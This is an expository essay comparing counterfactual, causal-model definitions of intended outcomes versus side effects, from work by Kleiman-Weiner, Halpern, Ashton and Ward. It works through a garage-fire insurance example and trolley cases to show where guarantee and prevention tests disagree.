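# Counterfactual definitions of intention in causal models and the cases on which they disagree

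## What a formal definition of an intended outcome has to decide

An action usually has many results, and the person who acts intends only some of them. Someone who drives to the shop for groceries also pollutes the air a little. A general who attacks a military target may expect civilians to die, and it matters whether he would have attacked without those deaths or was counting on them to demoralise the enemy. Moral philosophy and criminal law both rely on this distinction between intended results and side effects. Since 2015 a handful of researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence have tried to define it exactly. Their definitions are counterfactual, testing whether the agent would still have had reason to act the same way if a single result in a model of the situation were changed and the rest stayed the same.

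The earliest of these definitions comes from Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*. They wanted to explain how people judge trolley problems, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, reformulated the idea within a theory of causation. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, then revised it with AI systems in mind, partly because they thought the 2018 version got some cases backwards.

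All of these definitions concern what philosophers call the intention *with which* someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes this from intention for the future, which a book reviewer can have before opening the book, and from doing something intentionally, which can include results the agent never aimed at. For example, a man paid to pump water into a house who carries on after realising that the water is poisoned poisons the household intentionally, without intending or wanting the harm. A definition of the intention with which someone acts must specify which results the agent acted to bring about.

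### The garage fire as a causal model

Ward and colleagues give a simple example in which Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. They attach no numbers, so suppose Bob values the insurance at 100, the trouble and risk of lighting the fire at −10, and the loss of Alice's car at −5.

A structural causal model of this is a set of variables with equations saying how each depends on the others and on background factors. Write *D* for Bob's decision (1 if he lights the fire, 0 if he doesn't), *I* for the insurance payment and *C* for the destruction of the car, both again 1 or 0. Then:

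*I* = *D*

*C* = *D*

*U* = 100 × *I* − 5 × *C* − 10 × *D*

*U* is Bob's utility, a number for how much he values the overall result. It is 100 − 5 − 10 = 85 with the fire and 0 without it. Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these have a direction, since the fire produces the payment and not the other way around.

The equation *I* = *D* holds only because the insurer honours the claim, and *C* = *D* only because Alice parked beside the garage. With these background factors included, the equations are *I* = *D* × *S* and *C* = *D* × *P*, where *S* = 1 if the insurer pays and *P* = 1 if the car is there. A *setting* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call it a context) assigns a value to every background factor, so this model has four settings. A setting and Bob's choice together determine everything else, because the equations contain no loops and can be solved in order. In the plain story, the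 setting where the insurer pays and the car is there has probability 1, so the short equations are enough.

An *intervention* forces a variable to a value and leaves the other equations as they are. Forcing the payment replaces *I* = *D* with *I* = 1. This gives Bob 100 but doesn't change the garage or the car, since neither depends on *I*. If we instead learn that the insurer has paid, we can infer that there was a fire and that the car was wrecked, which we can't infer from a forced payment.

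The equations so far treat *D* like any other variable. An *influence diagram* marks it as a decision, using a graph with arrows for dependence and different shapes for decisions, ordinary variables and utilities. The agent supplies the equation for a decision by adopting a *policy*, a rule that gives its action for each possible observation. Bob observes nothing before he acts, so his policies are his two actions. If he could first see whether Alice's car was there, he would have four policies, two of which make the fire depend on the car.

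We can rank the policies by *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities in each setting, weighted by the probability of that setting. Suppose the car is there half the time. Burning the garage regardless gives 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 90 = 87.5. Burning it only when the car is away gives 45, burning it only when the car is there gives 42.5, and never burning it gives 0. Bob therefore burns the garage regardless, although he would prefer the car to be away. All three papers assume that the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, which lets us work out what the agent would have done had things been different.

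### What the fire would have brought

The later formulas also require a way to express how well off Bob would be if he lit no fire but the insurance turned out as it would have if he had lit one.

This is a *nested counterfactual*, one "what if" inside another. Answering it takes two runs of the model. In the first, Bob lights the fire, and we record the value of *I*. In the second, he doesn't light it, but an intervention forces *I* to the recorded value. Everything else in the second run, including the car, behaves as it would without a fire. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the forced variables as having "the values that they would have had if *a* were performed", where *a* is the action the agent actually took, even though the agent does something else in the second run. No single course of events could include both runs, but combining them separates the payment from the fire that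 produced it.

In the deterministic story the first run gives *I* = 1, so the procedure has the same effect as forcing *I* = 1. The two can differ when background factors vary. Suppose the insurer pays only half the time. The first run then gives *I* = 1 in the settings where it pays and *I* = 0 in the others. If there is no fire but the insurance is set as the fire would have left it, Bob can expect 50. Forcing *I* = 1 in every setting would give him 100, which is 50 more than the fire would bring him on average. A comparison meant to isolate what Bob gets from the fire shouldn't give him more in the alternative than the fire would.

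### Guaranteeing an outcome and preventing it

There are two natural ways to ask whether Bob acted for the sake of the insurance.

An outcome passes the *guarantee test* if another action would be at least as good, provided the outcome came about as it does under the chosen action. This is close to the first working definition in Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that another action also caused it would make that action just as good. In their example, Alice waters her plants but would no longer want to if they were going to grow anyway.

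The *prevention test* asks whether the agent would choose differently if the outcome could not come about. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, a study of how criminal law might apply to software agents, Ashton (2021) summarizes the counterfactual approach roughly as defining the intended outcomes as the smallest set that, if unobtainable, would change the best policy. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues take this approach by deleting parts of the influence diagram.

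Bob's utilities under each supposition are easy to compute.

| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 85 | 0 |
| Insurance guaranteed | 85 | 100 |
| Destruction of the car guaranteed | 85 | −5 |
| Insurance prevented | −15 | 0 |
| Destruction of the car prevented | 90 | 0 |

If the insurance is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 100, which beats the 85 that Bob gets from the fire. The fire's value doesn't change, because the guarantee only supplies what the fire would bring anyway. If the wreck of the car is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth −5 and Bob still prefers the fire. Preventing each outcome instead of guaranteeing it gives the same answer. If no payout is possible, the fire is a loss of 15, so he leaves the garage alone. If the car is saved, the fire is worth even more to him, so he still burns the garage. On both tests the insurance is an intended outcome and the destruction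 of the car is a side effect.

The two tests agree here because Bob's utility is a sum: the insurance contributes 100, and everything else about the fire contributes −15. The guarantee test compares 100 with 100 − 15, and the prevention test compares 0 with −15, so both depend on whether the rest of the fire would be worth having on its own. For the car, the rest of the fire is worth 90, so it would be. Except in exact ties, the tests agree whenever values add up like this. They can disagree when the value of one outcome depends on whether another occurs.

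The literature doesn't always keep them separate. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduce their definition by saying that an agent intends an outcome if he would not have performed the act if it had "no impact" on the outcome. But an act can have no impact in two ways. In their own example, a bomb makes no difference to its victim because he is about to die of a heart attack, or because he is wearing a bomb-proof vest. In the first case he dies anyway, and in the second the bomb can't kill him. Their formula is a guarantee test, which covers the first case.

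Both tests need a rule to stop unintended outcomes from being added to a set that already passes. If the insurance and the wrecked car are both guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 95, which is still better than 85, so the pair passes. If every member of a passing set counted as intended, the wrecked car would again count as intended. The definitions therefore also require *minimality*, meaning that no smaller set passes the test. The insurance passes alone, so the pair is not minimal and the wrecked car does not count as intended.

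The tests would exclude the destruction of Alice's car even if Bob were glad to see it burn. Suppose he dislikes Alice slightly and values the destruction at +5 instead of −5. Setting the fire is now worth 95 to him, but guaranteeing only the insurance still makes doing nothing the better choice, at 100. He welcomes the destruction but didn't act to bring it about. The tests therefore do more than separate the results Bob likes from the ones he dislikes, which seems right, since people are often pleased by things they never set out to achieve.

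A lawyer might still object that Bob knew what would happen to the car. Criminal law has a separate category, oblique intent, for side effects the agent foresaw as practically certain, and none of these counterfactual definitions is meant to cover it.

### The model stands for what the agent believes

Every number and equation above represents Bob's preferences or beliefs. The 5 measures how much he minds about the car, regardless of what it was worth to Alice. The model includes *I* = *D* because he believes that a fire will bring a payout.

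If Bob's policy lapsed last month without his knowing, we would still say he was after the insurance. But on the true equations, in which no payment ever comes, the fire is worth −15 and doing nothing is worth 0. Doing nothing is then better even with no outcome guaranteed, so the smallest set that passes the guarantee test is empty, which implies that Bob intended no outcome. On the equations Bob believed, the tests still identify the insurance as the intended outcome. Ashton explains that the English law of attempts also judges the accused on the facts as he believed them to be, so someone who plants a bomb without knowing that the police sold him a dud has the same intention as someone whose bomb works.

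False beliefs can also remove an intention. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and did kill him, but he didn't intend to kill him that way. Ward and colleagues get this result by giving Louis a model in which the uncle and the pedestrian are two separate people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead reason that, given what Louis believed, he would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian, so he intended neither the act nor the death.

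Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow for uncertain beliefs. They assign the agent's probabilities to whole models as well as settings, so an agent may be unsure how the world works as well as what state it is in. To judge blame, they let an observer replace those probabilities with the ones the agent should have had, because a drunk driver's confidence that he will hit nobody shouldn't excuse him. But to judge Louis's intentions, they use what Louis actually believed.

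### Where the definitions part

The garage fire is an easy case because Bob is sure what the fire will do, nothing else could have produced the payout, and he has one reason to light it and one alternative to lighting it. If any of these conditions is dropped, the definitions start to give different results.

The most obvious complication is chance. If the insurer pays only sometimes, a definition has to specify whether Bob intends the payment or merely hopes for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot. Ashton points to an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss. If he hits, he intended to, and a rule that excluded unlikely outcomes would let people attempt long shots with impunity. A definition has to handle both cases. It also has to specify whether, when the result varies, the agent intends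 the best possible value or whichever values gave it reason to act.

Partial control raises a different problem. Lightning might burn the garage on some nights, and the insurer would pay for that too. Suppose Bob lights his fire on a night when lightning was going to strike anyway. He acted for the money, but that night the fire made no difference to whether he got it. Whether he intentionally caused the payment depends on whether intention attaches to a variable across all the settings Bob thought possible, or to its value in one particular setting.

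A definition also has to allow for sets of reasons without counting mere side effects as intended. If Bob has a serious grudge, so that the destruction of Alice's car is worth 20 to him, the fire is now worth 110. Guaranteeing the insurance alone raises the value of doing nothing to 100, and guaranteeing the car's destruction alone raises it to 20, so neither outcome passes the test by itself. Guaranteeing both raises it to 120, which is more than the fire is worth.

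The choice of alternatives matters as much. In the original example, harm to the car has a disutility of 5 for Bob. If he could also stage a flood that brought the same payout, spared the car and had a disutility of 30, the flood would be worth 70 to him. Guaranteeing the insurance would not make the flood more attractive, because the flood already brings the insurance. The *reference set* is the set of actions with which the chosen action is compared. If it contains only doing nothing, Bob lit the fire for the insurance. If it contains only the flood, the insurance is no longer a reason for choosing the fire, and the only remaining reason is that the fire was less trouble.

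## Intended outcomes as those whose prevention would change the choice

The 2015 definition by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues needs no reference set, because it covers every policy available to the agent. We find the best policy in the influence diagram, remove some nodes, and find the best policy again. If the two policies differ, the removed nodes gave the agent a reason to act as it did.

### The best foreseen outcome

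Before we take anything out, the definition narrows down which results can count as intended. Each policy can lead to one or more complete outcomes, where a complete outcome assigns a value to every node. For each one, multiply its utility by its probability under the agent's best policy. The *best foreseen outcome*, *F*, is the one with the highest product:

*F* = the outcome *z* that maximises *U*(*z*) × *P*(*z* | best policy)

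Only the values that nodes have in *F* can be intended, so results the agent feared are excluded. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who performs a dangerous operation because it is the only way to save a patient with lung cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor was trying to affect whether the patient lived, but he didn't intend the death. If a cure is worth 100 and death 0, *F* contains the cure however unlikely it is, so the death can't count as intended.

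Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues justify using a single outcome by pointing to algorithms that plan for the likely course of events and replan if something goes wrong. *F* therefore contains no backup plans.

In the plain version of the garage fire, Bob's best policy has only one possible outcome: he lights the fire, the insurer pays and Alice's car is destroyed, for a utility of 85. If her car is there only half the time, the outcome with the car scores 85 × 0.5 = 42.5 and the one without it scores 90 × 0.5 = 45. *F* is then the outcome in which the car is away, so we can rule out the car's destruction as intended before testing anything. If the car is there 60% of the time, the scores are 51 and 36, so *F* again includes the car's destruction.

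The product is flawed because it depends on where zero utility is set. Suppose the insurer pays with probability 0.3. The fire is worth 85 if it pays and −15 if it doesn't, which averages 15, so Bob still lights it. The products are 25.5 and −10.5, so *F* contains the payment. Now add 100 to the utility of every outcome, including those in which Bob does nothing. This can't affect his choices, since every option gains the same amount. But the products become 185 × 0.3 = 55.5 and 85 × 0.7 = 59.5, and *F* now contains the refusal to pay. Bob can no longer intend the payment, although his preferences and beliefs haven't changed.

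The authors describe the foreseen outcome in words as both the most likely outcome and the best possible one. Here those are different outcomes, and the formula can give either, depending on where we set the zero of the utility scale.

### Taking nodes out of the diagram

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then define an intention as a set of nodes and their values that meets three conditions:

1. Each node has the value it takes in *F*.
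2. With those nodes "removed", the best policy is different from the original one.
3. No smaller set of nodes would also satisfy the second condition.

In the ordinary trolley case, called the *side track*, throwing the switch saves five people, worth 5, and kills one man, worth −1. If the nodes for the man are removed, throwing the switch is worth 5 and the agent still throws it, but if the nodes for the five are removed instead, throwing it is worth −1 and the agent does not. So saving the five is intended, and the man's death is a side effect.

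The loop track rejoins the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five people if the man's body didn't stop it. Under this definition, the agent intends to hit the man, since the plan needs the collision, but doesn't intend to kill him, because throwing the switch would still be the best policy if the trolley hit him without killing him.

Their third case needs two decisions. On the *side-side track*, one person stands on the main line and five on a side track, but a second switch leads from the side track to an empty one. Throwing the first switch makes sense only if the agent also means to throw the second. They add a small penalty for throwing any switch. Suppose each death counts −1 and each throw −0.05. Throwing neither switch is worth −1, throwing only the first is worth −5.05, and throwing both is worth −0.10. If we remove the person on the main line, throwing neither is best.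 If we instead remove the five, throwing only the first is best, at −0.05. Each removal changes the best choice, so the agent intends both rescues. Without the penalty, removing the five would leave a tie between throwing one switch and throwing both, and whether the agent intended to save them would depend on how we broke the tie.

The third condition is harder to reconcile with the examples. In the side-track case, both the fate of the five and the utility attached to it count as intended. But removing the utility node alone changes the best policy, so a set containing both isn't minimal. Presumably, a node is meant to count as intended if it belongs to any minimal set.

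### Removed, fixed or forbidden

A bigger difficulty is that the original paper has no rule for how a node can be "removed" when other nodes depend on it. If we delete the collision on the loop track, for example, the equation for whether the trolley reaches the five lacks an input. Two later papers fill this gap in opposite ways.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the earlier definition as a search for a minimal set of nodes "whose fixation" makes some other action at least as good. They don't specify the value at which to fix the nodes, but they call the definition close in spirit to their own, where the variables keep the values the chosen action would give them. Read that way, the earlier definition is a guarantee test. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds the original wording "a little ambiguous" and offers a modified version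 that is a prevention test, in which each node in turn is prevented from taking its value in *F*.

The original paper's wording supports reading the definition in terms of prevention. It refers to removing nodes, never to fixing them, and explains its verdicts by supposing that something is absent. In the loop-track explanation, a man is "hit but not killed", so his death is prevented. Guaranteeing his death would mean supposing that he dies whether or not anyone throws the switch. The side-side track explanation depends on what the agent would do if the people weren't there. Deleting the people isn't quite the same as preventing their rescue, but it is even further from guaranteeing it.

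The word "fixation" probably comes from later work. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite an unpublished 2016 manuscript by the original four authors as well as the 2015 paper. Kleiman-Weiner's doctoral thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (2018), restates the definition with the nodes "fixed" in the second condition and "removed or fixed" in the third. It doesn't give the value they are fixed to either. But it motivates the definition by analogy with causation, where one event causes another if the second would not have happened in a world without the first. For plans, the analogy means considering a world where the outcome doesn't happen, so even the revised wording is easier to read as prevention.

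Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition looks for minimal *sets* of nodes, while Ashton tests nodes one at a time. As Ashton points out, his test implies that someone with two insurance policies, either of which would justify the crime, intends neither payout. The choice between fixing and preventing an outcome doesn't affect the trolley verdicts, because the utilities there are additive.

### Ashton's procedure on the garage fire

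Ashton first rewrites the diagram so that all the randomness sits in separate background nodes, as in the equation *I* = *D* × *S* for Bob's insurance. The procedure is then:

1. Find the agent's best policy and the best foreseen outcome *F*.
2. Set aside every node that no decision influences. Bob can't intend the weather.
3. Take the remaining nodes from last to first. For each one, build a copy of the diagram in which the node can't take its value in *F*, whatever its parents are. Nodes further down respond as usual, with probabilities rescaled to make up for the missing value.
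4. For a chance node (an ordinary variable, neither a decision nor a utility), count its value as intended if the best policy in the copy is different.
5. For a decision node, count its value as intended if the best policy in the copy has a lower expected utility.

Decisions need their own rule because forbidding the chosen action always changes the policy. Under the fifth step, an action counts as intended only if losing it would leave the agent worse off. If Bob had two equally good ways of lighting the fire, he wouldn't count as intending the one he used. The order of testing doesn't affect the result, since each copy starts from the original diagram.

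We can see how the procedure treats means by adding a node *G* for the burning of the garage, so that *G* = *D*, *I* = *G* and *C* = *G*. Bob's utilities are as before. Everything is certain, so *F* contains the decision to light the fire, the burnt garage, the payment and the destroyed car.

| Value ruled out | Lighting the fire | Doing nothing | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of the car | 90 | 0 | No |
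| Payment | −15 | 0 | Yes |
| Burning of the garage | −10 | 0 | Yes |
| Decision to light the fire | not available | 0 | Yes, since Bob loses 85 |

Bob intends to burn the garage even though he doesn't value a burnt garage, because he would get no money if it couldn't catch fire. Ashton finds the same pattern in a Law Commission example in which someone bombs an aircraft for the insurance. In his version, the plane's owner intends to plant the bomb, blow up the plane and collect the money, but the passengers' deaths count as a side effect. He doesn't treat this as a reason to acquit, and he defines oblique intent separately to cover such deaths.

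The flaw in *F* also affects this procedure. In the version where the insurer pays with probability 0.3 and every utility is 100 higher, *F* contains the refusal to pay. Ruling out a refusal gives Bob the payment whatever he does, so doing nothing is worth 200 and the fire 185. This changes the best policy, so the procedure implies that Bob intends not to be paid.

The rescaling in the third step matters when a node has more than two values. With the original utilities, suppose the insurer pays Bob's claim in full with probability 0.5, pays half with probability 0.25 and otherwise pays nothing. The fire is worth 50 + 12.5 − 15 = 47.5 on average, and *F* contains the full payment. Ashton doesn't give the arithmetic, but the natural way to rescale is to drop the settings with the forbidden value and divide the remaining probabilities by their total. Half payment and no payment then have probability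 0.5 each. The fire is worth 25 − 15 = 10, which is still better than doing nothing, so Bob doesn't intend the full payment.

This is somewhat plausible, since Bob would have gone ahead for less. But no other amount can count as intended either, because *F* contains only the full amount. If we redraw the node with two values, *some payment* and *no payment*, ruling out the first makes the fire worth −15, so Bob does intend to be paid. Whether a result counts as intended can therefore depend on how finely we divide it.

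### Telling an agent that its plan will fail

All this assumes we know Bob's utilities, but a related thought experiment requires only his behaviour. An observer guesses the agent's goal and works out which available action makes it most probable. If the agent picks a different action, the observer concludes it doesn't have that goal. If the agent picks the expected action, the observer tells it that this action has no chance of achieving the goal and lets it choose again. If the agent then picks the next-best action, the observer tells it the same about that one, and so on.

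Each switch is further evidence of agency, so the result is a matter of degree. A rock has no actions to choose from, while an ant may pass a few rounds. Instead of telling the ant anything, we can block its path to some sugar and see whether it goes around.

Suppose Bob could also stage the flood from earlier, which brings the same payout and is worth 70 to him. When he learns that the insurer won't pay for a fire, the value of lighting one drops to −15 and he switches to the flood. When he learns that the insurer won't pay for the flood either, its value drops to −30 and he does nothing. In the influence diagram, preventing the payment removes it for both fire and flood at once, so Bob does nothing without first switching to the flood. The experiment removes the payment for one option at a time, which gives the observer a better chance of seeing what Bob is after.

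However, the observer ranks actions only by how likely they are to achieve the goal and ignores their disutility. If the flood had a disutility of 130 instead of 30, it would be worth −30 even with the payout. Bob would give up after the first message, and the observer would stop there with little evidence that he wanted the money, even though it was his only reason to light the fire. The experiment also fails if the agent knows about it and wants to hide its goal, since refusing to switch is enough to hide it.

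### Why prevention is attractive

The best argument for a prevention test is that people already use one. To explain why Bob burned down his garage, someone might naturally say, "He wouldn't have done it if the insurer weren't going to pay." Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from a very similar informal idea.

The prevention test also fits the idea of an intention as part of a plan. Kleiman-Weiner suggests in his thesis that an agent who keeps track of what it intends doesn't have to rethink everything after each event. It can carry on as long as things go as intended, and otherwise try to get back to the intended state. The test picks out the failures that would have changed the plan had the agent known about them in advance, and these are plausibly the ones worth watching for.

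Another argument, from Ashton, is that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need the agent's utilities for every combination of values, including ones that make no sense. In his aircraft example, whether the owner intends the explosion depends on how much we think the owner would value an insurance payout without an explosion. In an influence diagram, we need utilities only at the utility nodes. We assign 100 to the payment and −5 to the car, and add to get the value of any combination.

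This is more of an argument for influence diagrams than for prevention, since Ward and colleagues combine the same kind of utility nodes with a guarantee test. The prevention test can also require us to imagine strange situations, such as a plane exploding in mid-air while everyone on board survives. But what it asks us to imagine is often more ordinary than what the guarantee test does, such as an insurer refusing a claim rather than paying out on a garage that never burned down.

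### What happens instead

To prevent an outcome in a causal model, we have to replace it with another value of the same node. A node with two values allows only one replacement, but most real outcomes have more than two possible values. Suppose Bob is certain of full payment, but the payment node also has values for half payment and no payment. If we rule out full payment, we can't rescale the remaining probabilities, because they are all 0, so we have to choose a replacement ourselves. With half payment, lighting the fire is worth 35 to Bob and he still does it, but with no payment it is worth −15 and he doesn't. Whether he counts as intending the full payment therefore depends on which replacement we choose.

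The problem remains under uncertainty. If the insurer pays in full half the time, the fire is worth 10 after rescaling, but 12.5 − 15 = −2.5 after replacing each full payment with no payment, so the two methods give opposite verdicts.

The theory of causation that the 2015 definition builds on answers the same question by allowing an event to be a cause if *some* other value in its place would have stopped the effect. Under that rule, Bob intends the full payment, since getting nothing would stop him. Unfortunately, the rule also implies that he intends to destroy Alice's car. Suppose the fire could spread from the car to her house, and that the loss of both has a disutility of 150 for Bob. If the fire destroyed both instead of just the car, it would be worth −60 to him and he wouldn't light it.

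We could force the same replacement on every action, so that Bob gets half payment whether or not there is a fire. Doing nothing is then worth 50 and the fire 35, which gives the right verdict on the payment. If both car and house are destroyed either way, the fire is worth −60 and doing nothing −150, so the verdict on the car is also right. But paying Bob 50 for staying at home guarantees him a smaller payment and doesn't prevent anything.

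The most natural replacement is what would have happened if Bob had done nothing, which is no payment and an undamaged car. This gives the right answers. It combines the fire with the payment that doing nothing would have brought, whereas the guarantee test combines doing nothing with the payment the fire would have brought. But the replacement value has to come from some alternative action, and if we take it from the flood, Bob still gets his 100 and we have prevented nothing. So a prevention test needs something like a reference set. A guarantee test needs one too, but the value it holds fixed always comes from the action the agent chose.

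## Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition by minimal sets of variables and best values

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition relies on a guarantee test and has three parts, which cover the action itself, the variables the agent acted to affect, and the values the agent wanted those variables to take.

EU(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a*, calculated with the probabilities the agent gives to the settings before acting. In the plain version of the garage fire, setting the fire has an expected utility of 85 and doing nothing has 0.

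### Intending an action

Under Definition 4.1, an agent intends action *a* if:

1. it actually did *a*,
2. it could have done something else, and
3. EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*a*′) for every other action *a*′ it could have taken.

Bob lit the fire, could have left the garage alone, and prefers 85 to 0, so he intended to light it.

The second condition excludes things that merely happen to people. Someone who has an epileptic seizure doesn't intend it, because nothing else was open to them. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber holding a companion on a rope realises that he could save himself by letting go, and the thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that he didn't intend to let go, because he had no alternative at the moment his grip failed, even if he would have done it on purpose had he stayed calm. The case of a man who obeys at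 gunpoint is less clear. He intended what he did if we count being shot among his options, but not if we leave it out, because then he had only one option.

The third condition is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "intend". Suppose Bob miscalculates the costs and stages the flood in the earlier example, which is worth 70 to him, when the fire would have been worth 85. By this definition he didn't intend to stage the flood, although he planned it for weeks. The condition works well for accidents, since people usually prefer not to have them, but it also classes every poor decision as an accident. An agent that always maximises expected utility never makes a poor decision by its own standards, so the problem arises only for agents who don't always do so, which includes most people.

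Under this definition, an agent can intend an action even when an alternative would have been equally good. If matches and a lighter would have served Bob equally well, he intended to use whichever he used, whereas Ashton's procedure implies that he did not.

### Intending to affect a variable

Definition 4.4 is the main definition. Let *O* be the variable or set of variables we are asking about, and let REF(*a*) be the reference set, which never contains *a*. EU(*a*′ with *O*′ from *a*) is the expected utility of doing *a*′ when, in each setting, an intervention gives the variables in *O*′ the values that *a* would have given them. This is the nested counterfactual from the garage fire, averaged over the settings.

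The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if there is a set of variables *O*′, containing *O* and possibly others, such that:

(a) EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′ with *O*′ from *a*) for at least one *a*′ in REF(*a*), and

(b) EU(*a*) > EU(*a*′ with *Q* from *a*) for every *a*′ in REF(*a*) and every set *Q* that leaves out one or more members of *O*′.

Clause (a) is the guarantee test, and clause (b) is the minimality condition. *O*′ can be larger than *O* because an agent may have more reasons than it needs. For example, a bomber may want two people dead but would still plant the bomb if either one were going to die anyway.

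Bob's only alternative is to do nothing, so his reference set can contain only that action. His model has two outcome variables, the payment (*I*) and the destruction of the car (*C*), which gives four sets of variables to test. The fire is worth 85 in every row.

| Variables that take their values from the fire | Doing nothing is worth | Passes clause (a)? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| *C* | −5 | No |
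| *I* | 100 | Yes |
| *I* and *C* | 95 | Yes |

The set containing only the payment passes the test and the empty set fails it, so Bob intends to affect the payment. The only passing set that contains the car isn't minimal, so the car is again a side effect.

An agent can have more than one minimal set. Suppose the model also has a variable *G* for the burning of the garage, with *I* = *G* and *C* = *G*. Forcing the garage to burn while Bob does nothing then brings the payment and destroys the car. Doing nothing is now worth 95, so *G* alone is a minimal set. Bob therefore intends to affect both the burning of the garage and the payment, each through a separate minimal set. Ashton's prevention procedure gives the same result.

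When Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduce the definition informally, they give two conditions for the deterministic case. The agent would switch to *a*′ if the outcome were fixed as *a* would leave it, and the agent prefers what *a* does to the outcome to what *a*′ does to it. Only the first is a separate clause in the formal definition, but the second, or something very close to it, follows from clauses (a) and (b) together. In Bob's case, the empty set fails clause (a), so doing nothing is worth less than 85. The payment satisfies the clause, so doing nothing and still getting the payment is worth at least 85. Bob must therefore prefer having the payment to not having it, if he does nothing in either case. The same reasoning works for any minimal set and for whichever *a*′ satisfies clause (a), so an agent can't intend to affect something in a direction it would, on balance, rather avoid.

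The requirement that the empty set fail also means that an agent intends to affect something only if the chosen action is strictly better than everything in the reference set. If Bob used matches and the reference set includes an equally good lighter, the empty set passes, so he did not intend to affect anything. Definition 4.1 still implies that he intended to use the matches, so he would have acted intentionally for no purpose.

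Conversely, in the case where Bob wrongly chose the flood, he didn't intend to stage it, but he did intend to affect the payment by staging it. This is because the flood is worth 70 and the alternative, doing nothing, is worth 0, but doing nothing would be worth 100 if the payment were guaranteed. The paper doesn't discuss these results, but they follow from the formulas. They suggest that the first two parts of the definition fit together properly only if the agent chooses a uniquely best action.

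### Which smaller sets have to fail

Ashton restates Definition 4.4 in a way that subtly changes its meaning. He describes *O*′ as the smallest superset of *O* that passes, by which he means that no strict subset of *O*′ containing *O* passes. The original requires every strict subset of *O*′ to fail, whether or not it contains *O*.

This difference determines whether Bob intends to destroy Alice's car. Let *O* be the car and *O*′ be the car and the payment together. If both are guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 95 and setting the fire is worth 85, so the pair passes. The only smaller set that still contains the car is the car alone, which fails because doing nothing is then worth −5. On Ashton's wording, the pair is therefore minimal, and Bob intends to affect the car. On the original wording, we also have to check the payment alone, which passes because doing nothing is then worth 100.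 The pair is therefore not minimal, and the destruction of the car is a side effect.

This doesn't depend on how Bob feels about the car. Suppose his model includes a variable for tomorrow's weather, which he can't influence and doesn't care about. Guaranteeing the weather alone leaves the utility of doing nothing at 0, and guaranteeing both the weather and the payment raises it to 100. On the narrower check, Bob therefore lit the fire partly in order to affect the weather. In a model where utilities add up, we could in this way attach almost any variable that doesn't pass alone to one that does.

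The narrower check would also overturn the main result of Ashton's paper. He applies the 2018 definition to the owner who bombs his plane for the insurance, giving the payout a utility of 100, going shopping instead a utility of 1, and the passengers' deaths some negative utility. If that utility is −20, planting the bomb is worth 80. Going shopping is worth −19 if we guarantee only the deaths, but 81 if we guarantee the payout as well. So under the narrower check the owner would directly intend the deaths, whereas Ashton concludes that he does not.

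He makes a related mistake in his working. To show that the owner intends to affect the payout, the explosion and the presence of the bomb on the plane, he adds the deaths to make a set of four variables, and argues that this set must be minimal because he has added only one. But the original three already pass without the deaths. An explosion kills the passengers anyway, so guaranteeing the three makes not planting the bomb worth 81, the same as guaranteeing all four. His conclusion still holds under the original definition, because the payout, the explosion and the presence of the bomb each pass alone. Guaranteeing each one separately makes not planting the bomb worth 101, 81 and 81 respectively.

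So there is good reason to treat the paraphrase as a mistake rather than a rival version of the definition. Other restatements follow the original. Ward and colleagues' informal version requires that "no proper subset" pass, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) requires the set to be minimal with respect to the inequality itself.

### From the variable to its value

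Definition 4.4 identifies variables, but a variable can take values the agent does not want, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need a further step. In the lung operation example, let *O* be 1 if the patient is cured and 0 if he dies. Suppose the operation works 40% of the time, the patient will certainly die without it, and the doctor assigns a utility of 100 to a cure and −5 to the effort of operating.

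Operating is worth 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the doctor did nothing but the patient fared exactly as he would have with the operation, the expected value would be 40. So the doctor intends to affect whether the patient lives. But if the patient dies, it doesn't follow that the doctor intended the variable's actual value, 0.

Definition 4.8 adds the missing step. An agent intends to bring about *O* = *o* by doing *a* if:

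(a) it intends to affect *O* by doing *a*,

(b) in at least one setting with positive probability, doing *a* gives *O* the value *o*, and

(c) EU(*O* forced to *o*) ≥ EU(*O* forced to *o*′) for every other value *o*′ that *a* could give *O*.

Here EU(*O* forced to *o*) is the expected utility when an intervention gives *O* the value *o* in every setting. In Definition 4.4, by contrast, the forced value can vary between settings.

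Clause (b) limits the candidates to values the agent thought its action could produce, and clause (c) selects the best of them. Both cure and death are possible results of the operation, and a cure is better by 100. So the doctor intends to bring about the cure and not the death, even though the patient dies. When the agent is certain what its action will do, clause (b) leaves only one value, so clause (c) selects it. Bob therefore intends to bring about *I* = 1 in the plain garage fire.

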